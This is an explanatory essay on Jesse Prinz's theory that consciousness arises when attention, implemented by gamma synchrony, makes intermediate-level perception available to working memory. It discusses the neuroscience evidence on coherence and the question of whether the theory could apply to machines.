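# Gamma synchrony as the mechanism of attention, and whether the theory can apply to machines

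## What does Prinz claim about attention, and what is gamma synchrony?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz's attended intermediate-level representation (AIR) theory holds that a perceptual state becomes conscious when attention makes it available to working memory, the limited short-term store whose contents a person can use for report, reasoning and deliberate action. In *The Conscious Brain*, Prinz (2012) claims that the brain does this through gamma synchrony, in which the neurons that carry an attended perception fire together at a rate in the gamma band, roughly 30 to 90 cycles per second.

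That addition makes the theory harder to apply to machines. A typical artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. It can favor some information and keep it for later use, but it has no gamma rhythm. If the rhythm is part of what consciousness is, the network lacks something essential, whatever else it can do. If the rhythm is only the way brains do a certain job, someone could restate the theory in terms of that job, and the restated theory might apply to a machine. The choice between these views depends on how much neural detail a theory of consciousness ought to contain.

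### The AIR theory

Prinz uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as the look of a red wall or the sting of a burn. This differs from using information, because a brain can use information that its owner never experiences. Christopher Mole's (2013) review of *The Conscious Brain* describes one of Prinz's cases, a patient with unilateral neglect, an attention disorder that removes awareness of one side of space. The patient looked at two pictures of a house, one of which had flames coming out of a window on the left. She could see no difference between them, yet she consistently preferred the house without the flames, so her brain must have registered the fire and used that information. Philosophers often speak of "access consciousness" when information is available for reasoning and report, and Prinz's theory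 ties experience to one particular kind of availability.

The theory starts from the stages of perception, which Prinz takes from the vision scientist David Marr. *Is Consciousness Embodied?* gives the example of a hiker who meets a bear. Low-level vision registers small edges and bits of color. Intermediate-level vision joins the edges into the outline of a whole animal, at a certain distance, facing the hiker or turned away. High-level vision produces a representation that stays much the same whether the bear stands in profile or head-on, which is how the hiker recognizes it as a bear. In 1987 the linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed that experience matches the intermediate stage, and Prinz agrees. The hiker sees a whole bear from one side, rather than separate edges or a bear from no particular angle.

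This argument relies largely on introspection, but there is some laboratory evidence too. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010), Prinz points to experiments in which two colors alternate so fast that people see a single fused color. Low-level vision still distinguishes the colors, and they fuse only at the intermediate level. High-level cells can respond in the same way to an object facing left and an object facing right, even though any viewer can see the difference.

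Some conscious contents may come from outside the intermediate level. Mole quotes a young man with schizophrenia who described what he saw as made up of hundreds of pieces, which sounds like low-level content reaching experience. Mole concludes that the intermediate level is best read as the normal source of conscious contents, and that attention has to explain why they become conscious. On that reading, the theory depends mostly on attention, and so on whatever mechanism attention turns out to have.

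Prinz includes attention in his theory because intermediate-level activity can occur without experience. For example, a picture can flash by too quickly for anyone to see it and still affect what they do next. His main evidence comes from experiments on inattentional blindness. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock asked people to judge which of the two lines in a cross was longer, and briefly flashed a word, face or shape while they did so. Many people noticed nothing, but people did notice some stimuli, such as their own name or a smiley face. De Brigard and Prinz (2010), in *Attention and consciousness*, take the failures to notice as a sign that consciousness requires attention, and the cases where people did notice as a sign that attention is enough for it.

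In *Is there Consciousness Outside Attention?*, the philosopher David Chalmers doubts that such experiments can show that consciousness requires attention, because people report what they have attended to. Someone who says afterwards that there was no face may have had no experience of it, or may have had an unattended experience that left no memory. This is a weakness in the case for the AIR theory, and more experiments of the same design would not remove it.

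De Brigard and Prinz propose that attention is the process that makes perceptual information available to working memory. They think this process is common to activities that seem different, such as searching a crowd, tracking a moving ball and having a red dot among blue ones catch one's eye. The blog post *What is Attention?* objects that this is too narrow, since attention can guide action without working memory. Prinz can tolerate this objection. According to Mole, he tells critics who dislike his use of the word "attention" that they could drop it, because his claim is about the process.

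Being available to working memory is a weaker requirement than being stored there. Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, gives the example of a tiny flash of light that someone glimpses for a few milliseconds and never thinks about again. On Prinz's theory, the glimpse is conscious if working memory could have taken it up. Storage happens when the person notices what the thing was. The hiker may see a branch beside the bear and keep no record of it. The global neuronal workspace theory of the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, by contrast, requires information to enter a widely shared store before it becomes conscious.

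The weaker requirement also means Prinz must explain how the sight of the branch, if working memory could take it up but doesn't, differs physically from a sight that working memory could not take up. De Brigard and Prinz suppose that a change in how the cells respond allows their activity to travel forward in the brain, whether or not it ends in storage. Their "current best guess" is that the cells begin to fire in synchrony.

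### Spikes, rhythms and phase

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with electrical pulses. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron produces a pulse called an action potential, or spike, which lasts less than two milliseconds and travels down an output fiber to other neurons. Those neurons also spike if enough input reaches them within a short time.

An electrode inside the brain picks up the spikes of nearby cells together with slower changes in the voltage around them. To isolate the slower changes, researchers filter out everything above about 250 cycles per second and call the remaining signal the local field potential. Jia and Kohn (2011) explain in *Gamma Rhythms in the Brain* that this signal mostly reflects the input a population of neurons receives, whereas spikes are the output. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage from the scalp,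 and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's currents. Neither method needs surgery, but both add up the activity of so many cells that they cannot show which neurons fired.

These recordings rise and fall at many speeds, which researchers sort into bands. Jia and Kohn list delta (below 4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12), beta (12 to 30) and gamma (30 to 80), though other authors draw the limits a little differently. Gamma grows stronger when an animal sees something, attends, or holds something in working memory. But the signal is small, about 10 to 20 microvolts, and makes up between 0.5 and 10 percent of the power in the local field potential. Jia and Kohn leave open the possibility that gamma is a byproduct of how neurons connect to one another. They also note that neurons pass along only spikes, not the field. So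 gamma can affect what the brain does only if it is consistently related to when neurons fire.

Phase is the point a rhythm has reached in its cycle, given as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. At 40 hertz, a full cycle takes 25 milliseconds. In an invented example, two groups of 100 neurons send spikes to the same target cell, and every neuron fires once per cycle. If the groups are in phase, the target receives 200 spikes at almost the same moment, 40 times a second. If one group is delayed by 12.5 milliseconds, which is half a cycle or 180 degrees, the target receives 100 spikes at a time, 80 times a second. The total is 8,000 spikes per second either way. But if the target needs 150 spikes close together to fire, it fires 40 times a second when the groups are in phase and never when they are half a cycle apart. Ahmed and Cash (2013), in *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, describe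 the principle that inputs arriving together add up more effectively and are more likely to make the receiving cell fire.

Synchrony, in the broad sense, is a stable timing relation between rhythms, with or without a constant lag. The group that always runs half a cycle late is still synchronized with the other group, because the lag never changes. They would lose synchrony if the timing between them drifted. If one group ran at 42 hertz and the other stayed at 40, the faster one would gain two full cycles every second, and the two would pass through every phase difference in half a second. Coherence measures, from 0 to 1, how consistent the phase and amplitude relation between two signals is at a given frequency. Over a long recording, the pair with the fixed lag would score close to 1 and the drifting pair close to 0. A strong gamma rhythm at one place in the brain therefore does not show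 that it is synchronized with a rhythm somewhere else.

### From binding to consciousness

Ahmed and Cash trace the name "gamma waves" to a 1938 paper by Herbert Jasper and Howard Andrews, who saw the waves too irregularly to analyze them. The idea that such rhythms might play a role in perception came much later, from work on the binding problem. Different neurons respond to an object's color and shape, so when someone looks at a red square next to a green circle, the brain has to keep the red with the square. In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that neurons mark features as belonging together by firing at the same time.

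In 1989 Charles Gray and Wolf Singer found a rhythm that could do this. They showed moving bars of light to cats and recorded groups of neurons in the visual cortex firing together at gamma frequencies. Later that year their team reported that neurons 2 to 7 millimeters apart could fire in synchrony with almost no lag. The synchrony was greatest when one continuous bar crossed both regions the neurons responded to, as one would expect if synchrony marked the parts of a single object. This was still only a correlation. In a much later essay, *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*, Singer writes that most evidence linking neural responses to behavior remains correlative, which makes it hard to tell a cause from a side effect.

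Francis Crick and Christof Koch applied the idea to consciousness in 1990. They suggested that attention briefly binds neurons together by synchronizing their spikes at around 40 hertz, and that visual awareness depends on this. Their proposal contains most of the elements of Prinz's theory, but Prinz did not accept it at first. In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, written before his 2012 book, he called the physiological evidence for binding by synchrony not very strong. He added that cells in one person's head may fire at the same rate as cells in another's without creating a single consciousness shared by both. He thought synchrony could at most be a marker that helps a system integrate its experiences in some other way.

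This argument opposes synchrony only as an explanation of why sight and sound form a single experience. Synchrony could still have another role, and by 2010 Prinz took that role to be getting perceptual signals through to working memory. This resembles Pascal Fries's hypothesis of communication through coherence, which holds that one group of neurons influences another best when its signals arrive while the receiving group is excitable. In the 2012 book, Prinz includes the rhythm in the full statement of the theory, under the name "gamma vectorwaves".

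### Functions and the things that perform them

Functionalism is the view that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is. The usual comparison is with a clock, which is a clock because it keeps and shows the time, and we can know this without opening the case. Similarly, a functionalist might say that pain is whatever state results from injury and leads a creature to wince, complain and protect the injured part.

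The realizer is whatever performs the function in a given case. A swinging pendulum realizes timekeeping in a grandfather clock, and a vibrating quartz crystal does so in most wristwatches.

Timekeeping is multiply realizable, because a pendulum and a crystal can both keep time despite having little in common physically. Mole writes that most philosophers since the mid-twentieth century have thought the same of conscious states, supposing that a creature with a very different nervous system could have them. Prinz disagrees and defends a position he calls neurofunctionalism, which holds that conscious states have both neural and psychological properties, and that neither alone is their essence.

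Grain is the amount of detail in a description. "Shows the time of day" is a coarse description that fits a sundial, a grandfather clock, and a quartz wristwatch. "Counts the beats of a regular oscillator" is finer and excludes the sundial, which has no oscillator. "Counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal" also excludes the grandfather clock. All three descriptions are true of the wristwatch, so examining its mechanism won't show which one defines a clock.

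We can also describe the process in the AIR theory at different levels of detail. At the coarsest level, attention makes perceptual information available to a short-term store. At a finer level, it does this by coordinating the timing of signals. At the finest level, the signals are spikes and their timing follows a gamma rhythm. A machine without oscillations could fit the coarsest description, much as the sundial does. A machine built from oscillating circuits might also coordinate its signals by timing, without containing any neurons. If Prinz is right about the brain, all three descriptions are true of it, and that alone does not settle which one a theory of consciousness should use.

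## How could synchronized firing select what is attended?

A gamma rhythm could help select information because it makes neurons alternate, dozens of times a second, between responding readily to input and hardly responding at all. Signals that arrive when the neurons are responsive have more effect than equally strong signals that arrive at other times. Neuroscientists have worked out in some detail how this could happen, but they disagree about whether the brain uses synchrony to direct attention or whether synchrony simply results from one area sending signals to another.

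### How neurons produce a gamma rhythm

The gamma rhythm depends on excitatory cells, which push the voltage of the cells they contact toward the threshold for firing, and inhibitory interneurons, which push it away from that threshold. Most excitatory cells in the cortex are pyramidal cells, so the best-known model of the rhythm is called pyramidal-interneuron network gamma, or PING.

The philosopher David Yates (2018) describes the cycle in *Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness*. Input from elsewhere makes the excitatory cells fire. Their spikes excite nearby interneurons, which then fire and inhibit the whole group, so new input has little effect for a while. The inhibition wears off for all the cells at about the same time, so those still receiving input fire nearly together and set off the interneurons again.

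The speed of the rhythm depends partly on how quickly the interneurons respond and how long their inhibition lasts. In a hypothetical example, the interneurons fire 3 milliseconds after the excitatory cells and inhibit them for another 22, so the cycle takes 25 milliseconds and the rhythm runs at 40 hertz. If the inhibition lasts only 14 milliseconds, the cycle takes 17 and the rhythm speeds up to about 59 hertz. Interneurons can also produce a gamma rhythm by inhibiting one another, and this rhythm too comes from inhibition that builds up and fades. *Synchronization Through Uncorrelated Noise in Excitatory-Inhibitory Networks* (2022) distinguishes this mechanism from PING.

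As inhibition fades, an input becomes more likely to make a neuron fire. A resting neuron has a voltage of about −70 millivolts and fires at about −55. In a simplified case, an input that adds 15 millivolts will make a resting neuron fire. If inhibition has pulled the neuron down to −75, the same input brings it only to −60, and it does not fire. A group of neurons with a gamma rhythm therefore sends out spikes in volleys and is more sensitive to incoming spikes at some points in its cycle than at others.

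### How timing could favor one signal

Fries's hypothesis of communication through coherence, which he proposed in 2005 and revised in 2015, builds on this changing sensitivity. Yates illustrates it with two groups of neurons in the visual cortex, one responding to an apple and the other to a pear. Both send spikes to the same higher visual area. If the apple group's volleys arrive when that area is excitable and the pear group's volleys arrive when it is inhibited, the area responds mainly to the apple.

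Suppose the receiving area has a 40-hertz rhythm, and its cells respond readily for 8 milliseconds of each 25-millisecond cycle, centered on the peak of their excitability. The 8 milliseconds is only illustrative. Suppose also that spikes take 5 milliseconds to travel from either group to the receiver. For its spikes to arrive at the peak, the apple group has to fire 5 milliseconds earlier, which is a fifth of a cycle, so its rhythm must run 72 degrees ahead of the receiver's.

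The pear group also fires at 40 hertz, but half a cycle later than the apple group. Its volleys reach the receiver 12.5 milliseconds after the peak, when the window has been shut for 8.5 milliseconds and will stay shut for another 8.5. The pear group therefore has almost no effect on the receiver, even if it sends as many spikes as the apple group over equally strong connections.

Firing at the same moment as the receiver's peak would not work either, because the spikes would arrive 5 milliseconds after the peak, 1 millisecond too late. In this example, a sending group needs a lead of between 1 and 9 milliseconds, or about 14 to 130 degrees. The best lead in degrees also depends on the frequency of the rhythm. At 60 hertz, a cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so the same travel time makes the best lead 108 degrees.

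The pear group is harder to shut out if it fires at its own frequency. At 44 hertz, its timing would drift, and about a third of its volleys would arrive in the window by chance. Akam and Kullmann (2012), in *Efficient "Communication through Coherence" Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, found a similar problem in a mathematical model. Coherence could pick out a target signal, but accuracy fell badly when distracting signals oscillated in the same frequency band without a fixed timing relation to the target. The brain would therefore need to keep competing signals out of the window as well as get the attended signal into it.

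*Rhythms for Cognition* (Fries, 2015) proposes that the attended signal does both by entraining the receiver, or imposing its own timing on it. Attention makes the gamma rhythm of the attended group stronger and faster. Each of that group's volleys briefly excites the receiver and then sets off a longer period of inhibition, during which competing signals arrive. The PING cycle suggests why a faster rhythm would help. If the apple group fires every 24 milliseconds and the pear group every 25, the apple group gains a millisecond on the pear group each cycle. Eventually its volley arrives just as the inhibition wears off and starts the next round of inhibition before the pear group's spikes arrive.

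Something still has to give the attended group this advantage. In *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, Greenwood and Ward (2024) modeled one possibility, in which the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, sends a 10-hertz alpha rhythm to two connected visual areas. There was a lag between the alpha rhythms reaching the two areas, and another between the areas' own gamma rhythms. When the two lags matched, the gamma rhythms became more coherent and a new signal had a larger effect on the second area. In one pair of simulations, coherence was 0.64 when the lags matched and 0.51 when they were half a cycle apart. In this model, higher areas direct attention to one stimulus by cutting off the alpha rhythm to cells responding to the others. A person's goals or a sudden bright flash determine which stimulus is favored, and synchrony is the means of favoring it.

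### Measuring how constant the timing is

A common measure of synchrony is the phase-locking value, or PLV. Researchers take the phase difference Δφ between two signals at N moments and calculate:

PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(iΔφ)|

Each term exp(iΔφ) can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 at angle Δφ. The PLV is the length of the average of these arrows. If the phase difference never changes, all the arrows point the same way and the PLV is 1. Two arrows pointing in opposite directions cancel out, giving 0, and two at right angles give about 0.71. Unlike coherence, the PLV does not depend on the amplitude of the signals.

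The table shows the formula's results for invented sets of four phase differences. Each angle is how far the sending group leads the receiver in the 40-hertz example.

| Sending group's lead | PLV | Volleys arriving in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 72°, 72°, 72°, 72° | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| 42°, 62°, 82°, 102° | 0.93 | 4 of 4 |
| 27°, 27°, 117°, 117° | 0.71 | 4 of 4 |
| 72°, 162°, 252°, 342° | 0.00 | 1 of 4 |
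| 252°, 252°, 252°, 252° | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |

The pear group, in the last row, has a perfect PLV because it is always late by the same amount, but none of its volleys arrives in time. A high PLV therefore shows that the timing is constant, but not whether the volleys arrive when they should. Researchers also need many measurements for a reliable PLV, since four phase differences picked at random give an average PLV of about 0.45.

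In real brains, rhythms seem to sometimes hold a constant phase relation that transmits information poorly. *Gamma-phase relations between neurons determine the effectiveness of information routing* (Drebitz, 2026) reports recordings from different layers of the primary visual cortex in monkeys. Much more information about the stimulus passed between layers when their rhythms kept the best phase relation than when they kept a stable but poor one. A theory that explains attention by gamma synchrony therefore has to specify which phase relation counts as synchrony.

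### Binding, strengthening and routing

Researchers have proposed three roles for synchrony. The oldest is binding an object's features together. Synchrony could also strengthen a signal by making its spikes arrive together, or route the signal by determining which of several sending groups of neurons affects a given receiver. *Surface color and predictability determine contextual modulation of V1 firing* (2019) describes how interest shifted from binding to the regulation of communication between groups of neurons.

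Strengthening depends on how closely together the cells in a sending group fire, while routing depends on when they fire relative to the receiver's cycle. Even if all the cells in the pear group fired within a millisecond of each other, their very strong volley would still arrive while the receiver was inhibited.

Prinz's account of attention needs routing, because he holds that attention makes perceptual information available to working memory. Binding would not do this, since cells for red and cells for a square could fire together, marking the two features as one object, without their signals reaching working memory. A person can also attend to a single patch of color, where there may be nothing to bind. Strengthening would help a signal reach working memory, but it would not explain why one of two equally strong signals gets through.

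Even routing does not fit the AIR theory exactly. Communication through coherence explains how signals affect a receiver, whereas Prinz requires only that signals be available for working memory to take up. If synchrony only lets signals travel forward, as De Brigard and Prinz suppose, they still have to say how far a signal must travel to count as available, because a group of neurons that has entrained a receiver is already affecting it.

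### Does communication explain the synchrony?

Entrainment also makes the explanation look circular. The apple group synchronizes with the receiver by sending spikes that excite it and trigger its inhibition. But affecting the receiver in this way is already communication. If communication produces the synchrony, it is hard to see how synchrony could explain communication.

Yates has two replies. First, the synchrony between the apple group and the receiver can explain why the pear group fails to get through. This is not circular, because the pear group's failure did not produce that synchrony. Second, synchrony can explain how the apple group then keeps the apple represented in the receiver over a longer period, and why the receiver responds quickly if the apple moves or a fly lands on it.

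The second reply is that earlier communication causes synchrony, which then helps later communication. The apple group's first volley may reach the receiver by luck, or because it is stronger. It starts a round of inhibition, and the receiver becomes excitable again when that inhibition ends. If the group's second volley arrives then, part of its effect is due to the timing set by the first.

This removes the circularity, but it does not show that the brain works this way. The later volleys might have been just as effective if they had arrived at other times. Communication would then still produce synchrony, but synchrony would have no effect on communication.

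### Coherence as a by-product

Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues defended a view of this kind in 2021. The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) summarizes their argument that coherence follows directly from the connection between two areas and the power of their signals, and that communication does not require coherence. It compares coherence to someone calling to a pedestrian across a street. The sound reaches the other side, so the sounds on the two sides partly match, but the pedestrian may not hear the call over a passing truck or may not understand the language.

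The argument relies on the fact that the local field potential mostly reflects the input an area receives. When one area sends rhythmic spikes to another, the spikes produce rhythmic currents in the receiving area, and an electrode there picks up the sender's rhythm mixed with local activity. Recordings from the two areas are then coherent even if the receiving cells never fire in response.

Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, give the formula for a simple case with one sender and one receiver:

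coherence² = w²α / (w²α + 1)

Here w is the strength of the connection, and α is the sender's power at a given frequency divided by the power of the receiver's own activity at that frequency. With w at 0.35, a value from their simulations, and equal power in the two areas, squared coherence is about 0.11. If the sender's power quadruples, squared coherence triples to about 0.33, with no change in the connection and no adjustment of the sender's timing to suit the receiver.

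Greenwood and Ward describe experiments from the 2021 work that support this account. The fields of two areas were coherent in the beta band, around 20 hertz, although the receiving area had no significant beta rhythm of its own and its spikes did not lock to the sender's rhythm. This is strong evidence that fields can be coherent without the mechanism Fries describes. But the experiments did not involve attention, and they concerned beta rather than gamma. Greenwood and Ward suggest that both accounts could be right, and that synchrony could help transmit attended signals while coherence elsewhere is only a by-product.

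Dowdall and colleagues apply the by-product account to attention. Earlier studies of attending monkeys had found more coherence between two visual areas, V1 and V4, for the attended stimulus. The gamma rhythm in V1 had become faster but not more powerful, so a change in power could not explain the result. Dowdall and colleagues simulated two senders with equal power and equal connections, one at 62 hertz and the other at 66, and a receiver at 60 hertz that only added up its inputs over a short time. The 66-hertz sender had the higher coherence because the receiver had less activity of its own at 66 hertz to dilute the signal.

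In simulations with a single sender, the same kind of receiver slightly weakened fast inputs, so moving the sender to a higher frequency raised coherence even though less of the signal got through. This is a serious problem for treating higher coherence as a sign of better communication. Dowdall and colleagues propose a different measure, explained power, which multiplies squared coherence by the receiver's total power at that frequency to estimate how much of the receiver's activity came from the sender.

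These results weaken the evidence for communication through coherence but don't refute the theory. Even if coherence between fields is a by-product, the arrival time of spikes could still change their effect. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to send spikes at different points in the receiver's cycle and measure their effects.

Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025), in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal*, did this with two monkeys that were tracking a changing shape. Single pulses of current, delivered at random times, produced volleys of spikes in area V2, which sends signals to V4. The V4 cells responded substantially only if the volley arrived within a window of about a quarter of a cycle, near the peak of their excitability. At 40 hertz that is a little over 6 milliseconds, somewhat shorter than the window in the apple example. The artificial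 volleys also disrupted the monkeys' performance. In the sessions where stimulation made them miss more targets, they missed 31.9 percent when volleys came at the most effective phase, 15 percent at the least effective phase, and 12.5 percent without stimulation.

Since the pulses came at random times, this is good evidence that gamma phase influences the effect of incoming spikes. It fits an earlier experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2021), who stimulated the visual cortex with light and found that the cortex preferentially transmitted input coherent with its ongoing gamma rhythm. Both findings are hard to explain if gamma is a by-product and timing has no role. But the experimenters imposed the pulses in the 2025 experiment, so the results do not show that attention normally selects a stimulus by controlling when its spikes arrive.

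Attention could favor a stimulus in other ways. Dowdall and colleagues point out that attended stimuli often produce more spikes in V1, which might be enough to give them more influence. In *Principles of large-scale neural interactions*, Vinck, Uran and colleagues (2023) compare communication through coherence with several alternatives. Viable explanations of selective communication, in their view, include resonance, in which a receiver amplifies inputs near its preferred frequency, and non-linear integration, in which a cell's response is out of proportion to the sum of its inputs. But in simulations by Dowdall and colleagues, a resonant receiver had less coherence with the faster sender, the opposite of what the monkey studies had found.

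Researchers still disagree about the role of synchrony in attention. *Brain rhythms in cognition* (2025), a review that appeared a month before the stimulation experiment, says the work of Dowdall and colleagues calls into question whether phase synchronization controls attention. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026) attributes coherence and communication to a common cause. In its model, a process called normalization scales each neuron's response by the activity of the neurons around it. This makes the circuit resonate at certain frequencies, and both coherence and communication between V1 and V2 are strongest at those frequencies. Coherence could then be a reliable sign of communication without causing it.

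Prinz's account of attention could survive if the gamma rhythm turned out to be only such a sign. Attention would still make perceptual information available to working memory, but through higher firing rates or some other process, and Prinz would have to replace his proposed mechanism.

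## Is gamma synchrony part of what consciousness is, on Prinz's view?

Replacing gamma synchrony with another mechanism would change Prinz's theory more if synchrony is part of what consciousness is than if it is only the way human brains make perceptions available to working memory. *The Conscious Brain* contains passages that favor each view.

### How gamma entered the theory

Prinz developed the neural half of the theory over twelve years. In *A neurofunctional theory of visual consciousness* (2000), he started from Jackendoff's proposal about the intermediate level and added attention as a requirement. In *A Neurofunctional Theory of Consciousness* (2005), he divided the subject into three problems: what people are conscious of, where in the brain consciousness arises, and how certain states become conscious. The "how" problem has a very hard version, how any physical state could possibly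 be experienced, and a more tractable one, what happens in the brain when a perception becomes conscious. Gamma synchrony is an answer to the more tractable version. Prinz was already citing work on it in 2005, including an experiment on attention and synchrony published by Fries and colleagues in 2001.

De Brigard and Prinz offered synchrony as their best guess about how attention works, but they left open how attention and consciousness are related. Attention might cause consciousness, which would then be a separate process. Or attention might constitute consciousness, so that the same brain process underlies both. They thought the data fit both options, because consciousness would come and go with attention either way. Prinz makes stronger claims in his 2012 book, although the data there have the same limitation.

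### Vectors and waves

The "vector" in "gamma vectorwave" is an ordered list of numbers, which neuroscientists use to describe the activity of a whole population of neurons. Suppose a population has 100 cells that respond best to red, 100 to yellow and 100 to green. When someone looks at an orange, 60 of the red cells, 50 of the yellow cells and 5 of the green cells might fire in each gamma cycle, giving the vector (60, 50, 5). A lemon might give (15, 90, 20). The "wave" is the rhythm that makes the active cells fire at about the same point in every cycle.

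In this example, the vector determines which color the brain represents, and the rhythm can be the same for both fruits. If the same numbers of cells fired at scattered times, the brain might still represent orange, but on Prinz's theory the person would not experience it.

Other populations represent the orange's shape and have their own vectors. As Kemmerer explains the proposal, populations that represent different features keep their separate spiking patterns, and attention coordinates them only on the coarser time scale of gamma. On page 141 of the book, Prinz compares this to two radios playing different melodies while someone turns both volumes up and down together. Each melody stays intact, but a listener also hears both as parts of one larger pattern. The melodies stand for the spiking patterns, and the shared changes in volume stand for the gamma rhythm.

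Prinz also uses this coordination to explain why experience is unified, and he calls it "attentional resonance" in the title of his chapter on the subject. A summary of one of his talks on *Consciousness Online* gives the example of a yellow cab driving by. Binding joins the yellow and the shape into one cab, while the unity of consciousness is the fact that the cab and the street behind it belong to a single experience. Prinz argues that attention is a good candidate for the psychological process that unifies experience, and gamma synchrony for the neural process behind attention, so gamma synchrony is a good candidate for the way the brain implements unity.

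The same timing relation could not both bind features and unify the scene. To bind the yellow to the cab, cells for the cab would have to fire in step with one another and out of step with cells for the buildings, but to unify the scene, both groups would have to fire in step.

Attentional resonance also suggests an answer to Prinz's earlier objection that cells in two people's heads can fire at the same rate without the people sharing an experience. Two brains that oscillate together still have separate working memories, and neither can take up the other's signals. But if this is the answer, much of the unity of experience comes from signals sharing one working memory, and the rhythm makes them available to it.

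### The theory in full

Mole quotes the "fully unpacked" version of Prinz's theory from page 293. On this version, a perception becomes conscious when and only when gamma-range vectorwaves carry it at the intermediate level and "thereby" make it available to working memory. Prinz uses "working memory" to mean one specific system, which he identifies partly by its neural properties.

The word "thereby" requires the gamma firing to be what makes the representations available. A slice of brain tissue oscillating at 40 hertz in a dish would not meet the condition, because its activity is not available to any working memory. A perception that became available only because the cells carrying it fired more often would not meet it either. If attention in humans turned out to work through higher firing rates, the statement would imply that no human has ever been conscious, but Prinz would surely conclude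 that he had named the wrong neural process. People know they are conscious without knowing anything about gamma, so the neural part of the theory is a hypothesis that experiments could overturn.

It could still be a claim about what consciousness is. Chemists discovered by experiment that water is H₂O, and they could have been wrong, but H₂O is still what water is. The full statement could be the same kind of discovery. It could also be true of every human being without identifying consciousness with anything, because "when and only when" means that two things always occur together, without explaining why.

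### The level that matches experience

Prinz's main reason for identifying consciousness with something neural is an argument about quality space, which arranges experiences by similarity. In color space, for example, orange is closer to red than to green. In a passage on page 289 that Mole quotes, Prinz writes that the best candidate for the level where consciousness is located would be one that maps onto quality space "without remainder". He adds that this is the level at which to make identity claims if there is no successful argument for dualism, the view that experience is something beyond the physical. Prinz thinks there is a neural level that maps onto quality space in this way.

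A description is too coarse for the test if it fits different experiences. "Sees a fruit and can name it" applies to seeing an orange or a lemon. A description is too fine if it changes while the experience stays the same, as a record of every ion in the visual cortex would. A description of population activity might avoid both problems. Different colors produce different vectors, such as (60, 50, 5) and (15, 90, 20), and the movement of a few ions changes neither.

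This is a good argument for including some detail, but it supports the vector more clearly than the wave. Orange and lemon differ in their vectors, while their gamma rhythm may be identical. Prinz could reply that the same vector sometimes occurs without any experience, so vectors alone don't fully account for experience, and that adding the rhythm completes the account. But any other property that conscious representations have and unconscious ones lack would also complete it. On Prinz's own theory, availability to working memory is such a property, and it is psychological.

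The argument also doesn't show that neurons have to produce the vector. The same three numbers could describe voltages in an electronic circuit. The similarities and differences among the vectors would be the same, so the circuit would match quality space as well as the brain does. To reach a conclusion about neurons in particular, Prinz needs a separate reason to think that nothing else could realize a conscious state.

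### Neural and psychological essences

In Prinz's neurofunctionalism, the psychological roles that the relevant neurons play are essential for consciousness, so their neural properties are not enough by themselves. According to Mole, Prinz calls it "foolish" on page 287 to try to decide whether the neural properties or the psychological roles are the true essence of consciousness.

As a rough comparison, suppose that hearts are essentially both muscles and pumps. A heart preserved in a jar is then not a heart in the full sense, because it pumps nothing, and neither is a mechanical pump that moves a patient's blood but contains no heart tissue. Neurofunctionalism similarly excludes both the oscillating tissue in the dish, which has no psychological role, and a machine that plays the psychological role without the neural activity.

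The patient with the mechanical pump stays alive because the device pumps blood, whether or not it counts as a heart. Prinz's view doesn't explain why consciousness would be different. He has to show that a machine with the role alone would lack experience itself, as well as the human way of producing it.

### The case against multiple realizability

Most philosophers would expect him to fail, because they think mental states are multiply realizable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and perhaps octopuses all seem to feel pain despite large differences in their nervous systems. He thought robots and imagined Martians were possible cases too. The argument's first premise is that some mental kinds can have different physical realizers, and its second is that such a kind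 is not identical to any one of its realizers. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, so anyone who identifies consciousness with a neural process has to reject a premise.

Prinz rejects the first premise, at least for conscious states. Mole writes that Prinz develops an argument from the philosopher Nick Zangwill's 1992 paper "Variable Realization: Not Proved". Prinz first claims that particular mental states vary remarkably little in how they are realized in the actual world. He then argues that any inference about whether merely possible creatures, such as a Martian made of slime, would have conscious states relies so heavily on theory that it risks begging the question. For example, someone who says that the Martian would feel pain because it has a state with the same function as pain has already assumed functionalism.

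Some recent work supports the claim about actual variation. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes experiments in which ferrets could apparently still see after researchers redirected their optic nerves to the auditory cortex. This looks like vision with a different realizer. But skeptics point out that the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Neuroscientists also commonly assume that different species share neural mechanisms. Research on gamma depends on that assumption, since many recordings come from cats and monkeys.

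Memory is a better example of variation. Polger notes that it depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees, and he reports that multiple realizability is still the mainstream view. But bees can store information whether or not they experience anything, so the example shows only that a function can have more than one realizer. Extending the conclusion to consciousness requires assuming that consciousness depends on function, and Prinz would object to that assumption.

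A similar issue arises because a different part of the brain can sometimes take over a psychological function after an injury. The philosopher Ronald Endicott used this in 1993 as evidence against identifying mental kinds with neural ones. It would be a serious problem for a theory that located consciousness in a fixed set of cells, but it is a smaller problem for Prinz, because gamma synchrony is a way of firing that the new cells might share with the old ones.

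How much actual realizers vary also depends on how finely we describe them. Humans and bees both have neurons that produce spikes, but those neurons form different structures. A gamma vectorwave is a fairly specific kind of activity. To show that there is little variation at that level of detail, Prinz would have to show that all known conscious creatures use gamma synchrony for the same purpose, not just that they all have neurons. According to Mole, Prinz suggests on page 343 that it is an open question whether the working memory of cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, produces consciousness.

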